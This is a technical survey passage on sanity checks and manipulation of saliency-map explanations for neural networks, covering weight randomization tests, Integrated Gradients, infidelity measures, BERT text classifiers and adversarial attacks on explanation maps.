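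| Pixels compared | Signs | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| All | Ignored | Nearly 1.0 |
| Only those that aren't black | Ignored | About 0.4 |
| All | Kept | About 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the input multiplier, which is the same in both maps. They add that the sum of the IG scores approached zero as the network became random, but the display hides this change because it rescales every map to the same range of brightness.

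The reply shows that IG depends on the weights. Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown it to be trustworthy, and they agree that maps need better displays. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation and confirmed the reply's result on Inception-V3, as did *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) on an Inception model. These findings don't support Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same on photographs with few black pixels.

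Another response was to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that the classes compete for each pixel. On VGG-19, an older CNN, the modified maps were much more sensitive to cascading randomization than the originals. This fixes the insensitivity that the test detects, but because the method was designed to pass, passing is weak evidence that the new maps are faithful.

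### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images themselves may cause some failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights it. The two maps can then be similar without any fault in the method. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

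The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses. A comparison on one task therefore can't isolate the model's effect on the map. Yona and Greenfeld instead compare trained and random models on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the correct map should look different from a random network's.

They built three such tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a CNN to detect the deletion, which it did perfectly. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% test accuracy, and the maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for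 the second.

The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair came from a fixed group of five classes, and its class was the pair's label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network covered both photographs. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on all these tasks.

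The evidence consists of example images without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. These examples don't change the result on Inception-V3. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier's prediction for an ordinary photograph still gets a map that a random network would have produced, and can't tell this from the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that if both methods pass on well-chosen tasks, the test is too weak to distinguish them.

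### What remains when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between randomization tests and tests that alter the image. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and IG. Yet Guided Backpropagation does worse than those three under randomization. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Several of the researchers had helped to develop it and so had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

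Their first argument concerns noise. SSIM multiplies two factors, one for the average brightness of two patches and one for their patterns. For patches $A$ and $B$, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero as long as $c$ is small compared with the variances. A map of random noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, because the test rewards low similarity. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already contained this fact: noise had a similarity of about zero to everything. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this instead of the weights.

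Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map must give the grass a low score before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. They prove that the chance of the weaker group contributing more than a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. This bound rises to 25% if there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones, so the effect depends on how activations are distributed.

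Randomizing a layer may change a network even less if the network has skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network had hardly changed, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either. This part of the criticism doesn't apply to Inception-V3, which has no skip connections.

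These arguments are strong against ranking methods by how quickly their maps change. They explain less about why the Guided Backpropagation maps in the 2018 experiment still looked the same after the seventeenth phase, when no trained layer was left to preserve anything. That result needs another explanation, such as the edges that random filters produce. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a change in the weights should affect an explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect, not to compare two methods that are both affected.

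Their blurring test also has a weakness, which they acknowledge, because it evaluates the network on partly implausible images. But it keeps the trained network, while randomization replaces it with one that nobody would use.

### A smoother test and a cheaper one

Two members of that group helped develop fixes for the test, which Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input, so that noise helps a method less. It also randomizes from the bottom up, which removes the strong activations of the early layers first. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains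 only a small part of the differences.

The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat e$ is the map from the random one. A rise from 2 to 3 gives $q = 0.5$, and no change gives 0. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should be less orderly. This assumption is questionable because the one-filter network above has random weights and a very orderly gradient map.

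With this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of their order in 2018. Hedström and colleagues also included a method that assigns scores at random and should come last. This random method ranked lower than it had under the original test, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a variant of LRP sometimes ranked below it by small margins.

They then assessed the tests' reliability by checking whether the scores stay stable under slight disturbances and react to severe ones. One of the two new versions was the most reliable in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the best version in each combination between 0.55 and 0.74, often with overlapping margins of error. The repairs help a little, but a reversal of the ranking under such an unreliable measure isn't good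 evidence that Guided Backpropagation is the better method. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so every method passes if any change is enough.

### How researchers use the test now

The test remains standard despite the criticism. Researchers have applied it to object detectors (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023), and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of measures for explanations, classifies it as a measure of fidelity. Some recent papers take the objections into account. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the problems with top-down randomization and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after full randomization and omits SSIM, but it keeps rank correlation, which noise can lower just as easily.

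Other papers still treat a larger change in the map as a better result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and scores each explanation as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomization. The paper calls this a fidelity test, but a map of pure noise would score close to the maximum.

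The result of a randomization test also depends heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own map of important image patches. After full randomization, the rank correlation between the old and new patch scores was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Smooth maps with only positive scores have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are. SSIM may have misrepresented Grad-CAM on Inception-V3 in a similar way.

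The result also depends on how many layers are randomized. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the cascading test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. The rank correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad when only the final classifier layer was randomized, and 0.18 and 0.26 when the whole network was. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The argument by Binder and colleagues suggests instead that part of what SmoothGrad describes remained while the lower layers kept their trained weights.

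Full randomization avoids this ambiguity and is sensible when a method's maps resemble edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used it for that reason on a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions selected for the trained and random networks overlapped in only 4% of their combined area. The method is therefore not just an edge detector. Testing whether the selected pixels are sufficient for the trained network is a separate step that requires running the network on them.

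Passing a weight-randomization test cannot establish that an explanation method is faithful. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and fill the map with its output. Any change in the weights would give an unrelated map, so the method would pass every version of the test that rewards low similarity, even though its maps contain no information about which pixels matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

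Whether an explanation method must pass the randomization test depends on what it is used for. A developer who has retrained the cow classifier to stop it relying on grass needs maps that change with the weights, and should reject a method whose maps stay the same when all the weights are randomized. But for a photograph of a single object on a blank background, two very different networks may depend on the same pixels, and a coarse map that highlights those pixels can be faithful to both networks.

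## The randomization test on images and on text

A bird's outline stayed visible in the IG maps of a randomized Inception-V3 partly because IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. This difference, called the input multiplier, doesn't depend on the model's weights, so randomizing them can't change it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, by Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI, compares IG with and without the multiplier in a cascading randomization test.

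They tested two classifiers. They describe the image classifier only as an "Inception model", but its layer names match those of Inception-V3 in the PyTorch library. The text classifier was BERT, a transformer language model rather than a CNN, which they fine-tuned to tell praise from criticism in SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The averages below are based on ten samples per classifier, so only large differences mean much.

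### The input multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues use "global" for IG with the multiplier and "local" for IG without it:

$$E_{\text{local}}(x) = \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big(\bar x + t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt, \qquad E_{\text{global}}(x) = (x - \bar x)\odot E_{\text{local}}(x).$$

A local score is the average rate at which the class score changes with a feature. A global score is the feature's contribution to the difference from the baseline.

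For a linear model $S(x) = w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so local IG is $w$ and global IG is $w \odot (x - \bar x)$. Adebayo and colleagues give half this value for global IG in their 2018 paper. The extra factor of one half doesn't follow from the standard definition, and it breaks the summation property. With $w = 3$, $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6, but the halved formula gives 3. The error doesn't affect their experiments, because halving every score in a map leaves its correlations unchanged.

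The multiplier's effect is easy to see on a sparse image. Take a digit 7 on a grid of four rows and three columns, with six white pixels of value 1 and six black ones of value 0. Multiplying it by two unrelated random gradients could give these maps:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.9 & 0.7\\ 0 & 0 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 1.0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.3 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0 & 0.9\\ 0 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & -0.7 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

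Both maps show a 7, although neither gradient contains any information about the digit. The maps' rank correlation is −0.12 with signs and 0.87 on absolute values. Among the six white pixels, the correlation of absolute values is 0.09, so nearly all of the similarity comes from the zeros the maps share.

On real MNIST digits, the multiplier also affects scores outside the black pixels. The strokes have grey edges, so brightness alone gives some pixels larger scores than others. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by random vectors, without any network, and reproduced the correlation of about 0.4 that they had found for randomized networks.

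Random signs normally scramble such a map even when its outline survives, but they apparently don't scramble the maps from SplitLRP, the method in *Hidden Monotonicity*. SplitLRP is equivalent to a scaled version of gradient times input on a network stream with only non-negative weights. After the last layers of VGG-16 were randomized, its maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients, but non-negative weights also prevent the gradient from changing sign, which may be part of the reason.

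### Inception with and without the multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized the Inception model from the top down, with ten random draws at each step. From the third step on, the local maps looked random, while the global maps still showed the object. The SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high for global IG as for local IG. The multiplier therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the similarity.

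They also removed the input multiplier from other methods, including DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline. Without the multiplier, these methods responded to randomization. Guided Backpropagation has no input multiplier and still failed, so its problem is how it alters the gradients.

Removing the multiplier changes what the map describes, so it is more than a fix. With a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing to the output difference in any network, and a global map should therefore give it zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of the map comes from the photograph.

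### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Besides comparing maps before and after randomization, Kokhlikyan and colleagues scored them with two measures from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity compares the output change that a map $\Phi$ predicts with the change that occurs when a perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, S, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(S,x) - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

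Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}(\Phi, S, x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \big\|\Phi(S,y) - \Phi(S,x)\big\|.$$

Lower is better for both, but max-sensitivity is useless alone. A method that returns the same map for every input gets a perfect zero.

Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbation. In the earlier example of a score that levels off at $x = 1$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and local IG is 0.5. A perturbation of $I = 2$ lowers the output by 1. The gradient predicts no change, so its infidelity is 1, while local IG predicts the fall exactly. A perturbation of $I = 0.1$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is exact and local IG has an infidelity of 0.0025.

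Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for some perturbation. The gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular random choice of features to remove. If $I$ is always the full difference from the baseline, any map that satisfies the summation property is optimal. A low infidelity score therefore means little unless we know which perturbation was used.

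In one experiment, the explanation that minimized infidelity was also the one that helped people most. Two classifiers were trained on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying on the picture and the other on the caption, and both had test accuracy above 95%. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed whether each classifier used the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with gradient, SmoothGrad and IG maps. The first explanation had a large advantage, though, because its perturbations removed exactly the two parts that people had to choose between.

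### A better score for a ruined classifier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues report these averages for the Inception model. Each row includes the randomization of all the layers above it.

| Randomized down to | Infidelity, global IG | Infidelity, local IG | Max-sensitivity, global IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained model) | 2.84 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |
| Final linear layer | 0.064 | 0.000002 | 0.29 |
| Mixed_7 | 1,234 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
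| Mixed_6 | 12,719,876 | 17,916 | 0.38 |
| Mixed_5 | 826,694 | 14,483 | 0.40 |
| Conv2d_4a | 118,765 | 2,443 | 0.44 |
| Conv2d_3b | 22,535 | 1,019 | 0.45 |
| Conv2d_2b | 6,237 | 213 | 0.39 |
| Conv2d_2a | 139,540 | 3,072 | 0.39 |
| Conv2d_1a (whole network) | 1,360,343 | 3,497 | 0.32 |

They interpret the rise in infidelity from the third row on as a loss of trustworthiness. But randomizing the final layer had already destroyed the classifier, and infidelity fell from 2.84 to 0.064 at that step.

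They don't discuss this fall, so the explanation here is an inference. Infidelity is a squared error in units of the class score, so it depends on the output scale. Multiplying every class score by a positive constant $c$ leaves the classifier's answers and accuracy unchanged, but it multiplies the IG scores and output changes by $c$ and the infidelity by $c^2$. Shrinking the outputs to 15% of their original size would therefore reduce infidelity from 2.84 to 0.064. Such shrinkage is plausible, because trained final weights produce a high score for the correct class and random ones don't. It would also fit the shrinking sum of IG scores that Sundararajan and Taly observed on MNIST.

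Two other details in the table fit this explanation. Local IG used small random perturbations instead, and its infidelity fell by a similar factor, about 50 compared with 44. Max-sensitivity hardly changed at any step. Yeh and colleagues rescale each map to unit length before calculating max-sensitivity, so a change of scale would not affect it if Kokhlikyan and colleagues did the same.

The enormous values further down probably also partly reflect scale, since random layers can amplify activations as well as shrink them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest numerical error as another cause. They used the full difference from the baseline as the perturbation for global IG, so exact IG should score zero by the summation property. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points, and this average is less accurate when the gradient is erratic. On this reading, the global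 column mostly measures the error in calculating IG rather than how well IG describes the network.

Yeh and colleagues mostly avoid the scale problem because they compare methods on the same network. They also multiply each map by its optimal constant before scoring it, but the score still depends on the scale of the output. We could compare different networks by dividing infidelity by the average squared output change, which would cancel $c^2$. Without such a correction, we can't conclude from the fall to 0.064 that IG explains the ruined classifier better.

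### Smoothing the network

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tried to reduce infidelity by changing the network. They replaced ReLU with Softplus, and max pooling with LogSumExp:

$$\text{Softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u), \qquad \text{LSE}(u_1,\ldots,u_n) = \log\sum_i e^{u_i}.$$

Both are smooth approximations. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its gradient is 0 at an input of −0.01 and 1 at 0.01. The slope of Softplus at these inputs is 0.4975 and 0.5025. With fewer sudden jumps, a program can calculate IG more accurately from the same number of points. Infidelity dropped significantly after each replacement, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more reliable.

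The explanations became more reliable for the smoothed network, but that network is a different model because it replaces ReLU with Softplus and max pooling with LogSumExp. For an input of zero, Softplus outputs about 0.69, while ReLU outputs 0. When nine values in a pooling window are equal, LogSumExp exceeds their maximum by $\log 9$, about 2.2. These differences pass through many layers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report the smoothed network's test accuracy.

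A sharper version, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta u})$, differs from ReLU by at most $0.69/\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ therefore keeps the network closer to the original, but makes its gradients less smooth because the slope changes more abruptly. If the only problem is numerical error in IG, using more points along the path is better because it doesn't change the network.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that grainy gradient maps often reflect the network's real dependence on fine detail. In their analysis, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM explain a smoother surrogate of the network, and the explanation gap is the difference in average spatial frequency between the explanations of the original and the surrogate. The gap measures how much fine detail the smoothing removed. A gap of zero doesn't establish fidelity,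 because two maps can have the same average frequency and highlight different objects.

Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can help. On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. The two results are compatible. They used large perturbations, for which the average slope over a neighbourhood may predict the output better than the slope at one point. The fine detail that SmoothGrad removes matters for small perturbations.

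Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained networks with a smoothed ReLU from the start. Across four image settings with ten training runs each, smoother activations gave smoother gradient maps. If the smooth network is also the one people use, its plain gradient describes that network rather than a substitute model, and its accuracy shows whether it is good enough for the job.

### Why the effect fades in text

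On the BERT classifier, the maps before and after randomization had a median cosine similarity close to zero for both versions of IG. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to how they scored words. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a vector of several hundred numbers, which mean nothing to a reader individually. They added up the IG scores over these embedding dimensions:

$$s_j = \sum_d (x_{jd} - \bar x_{jd})\, g_{jd},$$

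where $j$ is the word, $d$ the dimension and $g$ the averaged gradient. When $g$ is random, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and nothing in the multiplier fixes the sign or rank of the sum.

The multiplier still has some effect. If the entries of $g$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $s_j$ has standard deviation $\sigma\|x_j - \bar x_j\|$, so words whose vectors are further from the baseline tend to get larger scores in absolute value. The effect is weak if these distances are similar for most words. In a digit image, by contrast, every black pixel is at distance zero from a black baseline.

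Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps respond more to randomization for text than for images. Their measures exaggerate the difference, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which keeps the signs, for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the typical values were close to zero. The text values varied more, but this is expected for short sentences, because the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of seven words has a standard deviation of 0.41.

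They also note that infidelity stayed low or even decreased on the text model, and take this as a sign of more trustworthy explanations. The averages are around $10^{-17}$, which corresponds to a gap of a few billionths. That is smaller than the rounding error of the arithmetic such models normally use, so differences between these values are meaningless. For the single sentence "it is such a fantastic movie", they report much larger values of 0.75 for the trained model and 0.016 after randomizing the classifier layer. This drop resembles the one on Inception and probably has the same explanation.

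### Other randomization tests on text

Summing over the embedding dimensions makes IG sensitive to the weights, but it may also discard useful information. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of turning a word's vector of scores into one number. The first is averaging, which ranks words exactly as summing does. The second is taking the vector's length (its L2 norm), which prevents cancellation but loses the sign. For gradient times input on a text CNN that classified whether one sentence follows from another, the overall score was 0.88 with the L2 norm and 0.58 with averaging. This score combines five properties, including agreement with human highlighting, so it doesn't measure fidelity alone.

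Their study also included a form of randomization test on CNNs. They trained five copies of each model and left five others with random weights, then checked whether pairs of models that differed more in their internal activations also differed more in their explanations. No method was best throughout, though LIME and the gradient-based methods often did well. This test is more informative than checking whether the maps change at all, because it checks whether they change in proportion to the networks. It doesn't show which layers a map depends on, and no one seems to have published a cascading test on a text CNN.

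In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested four transformers on four datasets, including BERT on SST-2. They used the L2 norm and randomized only the layers on top of the language model. For each text, they took the top 25% of words in each of two explanations and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either set. Two random sets of words would score about 14%. The table shows the averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

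| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For BERT on SST-2, the IG overlap between the trained and untrained model was 49%. Kokhlikyan and colleagues had found almost no similarity on the same dataset with the same kind of model, even when they randomized only the classifier layer. The L2 norm probably explains much of the difference, because it removes the signs that randomization scrambles. The underlying language model also kept its trained weights, so some of what the maps describe was still there, as Binder and colleagues argue for images.

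Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in the order of importance given by the explanations until the prediction changed. Even on untrained models, this took fewer deletions than removing words in random order. The researchers treat this as a failure, but an untrained model still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should identify those words.

Their comparison of two trained models is harder to dismiss. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their top layers and agreed on the vast majority of predictions, yet they shared only 56% of their most important words according to IG. Zafar and colleagues call such models functionally equivalent and expect their explanations to match. But like the two cow classifiers, the models may rely on different features. In a review with several words of praise, each model could rely on different ones.

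## Changing the explanation while the accuracy stays the same

Zafar and colleagues' text classifiers got conflicting explanations without anyone intending it. Other researchers have caused such conflicts deliberately, by changing the input image or the network's weights in ways that barely affect the network's answers. Test accuracy can't show whether the explanation changed because the method is faulty or because the network now computes something different, which the explanation correctly describes.

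### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for invisible changes to a photograph that would move its saliency map as far as possible. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small CNN, classified correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A program adjusted each photograph over 300 small steps and kept only versions that SqueezeNet still gave the original label. In one example, the saliency map for a trailer truck moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

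The search succeeded against gradient maps, DeepLift and IG, although IG was the hardest to change. Even with random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, the new 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3 to test a different kind of explanation, the influence function, which estimates how much each training image affects the loss on a test image. They kept the ImageNet weights, retrained only the final layer to tell roses from sunflowers on 1,000 photographs, and reached 97.5% validation accuracy. When they perturbed 200 test photographs by up to 8 per pixel value, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

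In this case, the network's internal computation must have changed. The influences depend on the test photograph only through the prediction error and the 2,048 numbers that enter the final layer. Changing the size of the error would multiply every influence by the same factor, which would not change their ranking. The perturbation must therefore have changed the pattern of the 2,048 numbers, which changed the influences.

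Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their saliency results similarly. They think the gradient maps for the original and perturbed photographs are both correct, and that the difference between them comes from the network. Under one of the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg describe, such a jump would instead be a flaw in the explanation. Max-sensitivity counts it as a defect whether it comes from the network or the explanation.

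They explain the fragility by the large number of pixels. For a single unit with score $S = g(w \cdot x)$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient at every pixel by the relative amount

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta.$$

If $\delta$ has size $\epsilon$ at every pixel and the same sign as the weight there, then $w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the length of $w$ is fixed, this sum can grow with the square root of the number of pixels. But every pixel's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The map that Ghorbani and colleagues measured doesn't change either, because they rescaled its scores to add up to 1. To explain their results, we need a network whose gradient can change direction as well as size.

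One ReLU is enough for that. The score $S = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ equals the larger of its two inputs, and it is 1.00 at both of these points:

| Explanation (baseline 0 where needed) | At $(1.00,\ 0.99)$ | At $(0.99,\ 1.00)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
| IG | $(1.00,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1.00)$ |
| Shapley value | $(0.505,\ 0.495)$ | $(0.495,\ 0.505)$ |

Every entry is an exact calculation. The gradient jumps because the score responds to a different input at each point. IG satisfies the summation property but also jumps, because its whole path stays on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. The Shapley values also add up to the score, but they barely change. A jump is therefore correct if the user wants to know how tiny changes at that exact point affect the score, but misleading if the user wants to know which inputs could support the score.

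### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new explanation map in advance. They perturbed a photograph of a dog until its map looked like the map of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence. On VGG-16, they tested six methods, including IG, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, on 100 images each. The new maps closely resembled the targets, every predicted label stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

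Their explanation uses the surface formed by all images with the same class score. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. On a circle of radius $r$, a step of length $s$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians. A step of 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01, and by about half a degree if the radius is 1.

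For a network with Softplus in place of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this turning. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score, and provided the gradient doesn't vanish between them,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of the Softplus. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so there is no limit. In the two-input example, the points with score 1.00 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle, where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

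Dombrowski and colleagues therefore calculated the map on a copy of the network with a small $\beta$. As they lowered $\beta$, the map of the manipulated photograph returned to the original one. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps also had less effect. With $\beta = 10$, the gradients in the two-input example become nearly equal, at $(0.525,\ 0.475)$ and $(0.475,\ 0.525)$. The smoothing also raises the score from 1.00 to 1.06.

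The theorem gives an upper limit, so strong curvature allows a map to change but doesn't prove that it will. It also covers only gradient maps, while the experiments changed five other kinds of map as well. Still, curvature is a good reason to doubt that the manipulated gradient maps are wrong about the manipulated images. Both papers give a reason not to use a single gradient map to locate the evidence for a diagnosis, since a doctor would expect two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis to have the same evidence in the same place.

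### The same image in different numbers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a case in which curvature plays no part. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. A unit in the first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ before its ReLU. Replace $x$ with $x' = x + m$ and the constant $b$ with $b' = b - w \cdot m$. The unit then computes

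$$z' = w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b = z.$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs and the accuracy are identical. The gradient $g$ of the class score is identical too, because the weights haven't changed. But gradient times input becomes

$$x' \odot g = x\odot g + m \odot g,$$

and the extra term $m \odot g$ appears in the map.

Suppose a linear model scores two pixels, one white and one black, with values $x = (1, 0)$, weights $w = (2, -1)$ and constant $b = 0$. The score is 2, and gradient times input gives $(2, 0)$. Subtracting 1 from both pixels makes white 0 and black −1. Changing the constant to 1 keeps the score at 2, but gradient times input now gives $(0, 1)$. All the credit has moved from the white pixel to the black one and the constant.

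Kindermans and colleagues shifted the MNIST pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] for a multi-layer perceptron. Accuracy was 98.3% with both ranges. The gradient times input maps changed, but the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, although it failed weight randomization on Inception-V3.

The IG map depends on the baseline. If the baseline is always the zero vector, it represents a black image in one version and a white image in the other, and the maps differ. If the baseline is black in both versions, $x - \bar x$ doesn't change and neither does the map. Kindermans and colleagues also chose shifts that vary across the image, including a checkerboard and a drawing of a cat. A uniform baseline set to the lowest pixel value doesn't cancel such a shift, and the checkerboard showed up in the IG maps of a digit. Shifting the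 baseline by the same $m$ would cancel the shift exactly.

Both gradient times input maps correctly show contributions relative to zero, but zero means a different image in each version. The method doesn't let the user choose this reference, and how the file stores black doesn't matter to someone looking at a digit. The network does the same computation after its first step, so an unstable function can't explain the difference between the maps. The experiment therefore counts against gradient times input, and against any IG map whose baseline the user hasn't justified. Accuracy can't help us choose between the versions because it is the same by construction.

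### Changing the weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and trained three ImageNet networks a little further, rewarding both correct labels and misleading maps. In some versions the maps highlighted the frame of every photograph. In others, the researchers tried to swap the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in images that contained both. They made eight altered versions of each network, with these accuracies on the whole validation set:

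| Network | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after | Top-5 accuracy before | Top-5 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 90.9% | 89.8–90.7% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 92.9% | 91.3–92.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% | 92.0% | 90.4–91.6% |

When the researchers trained networks to make Grad-CAM misleadingly highlight the image's frame, they counted between 82% and 97% of 10,000 validation images as successes, depending on the network. Swapping the highlighting of two objects was harder, and on DenseNet121 it worked on at most 4% of the test images. SmoothGrad was also harder to manipulate, and a visually convincing result on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points.

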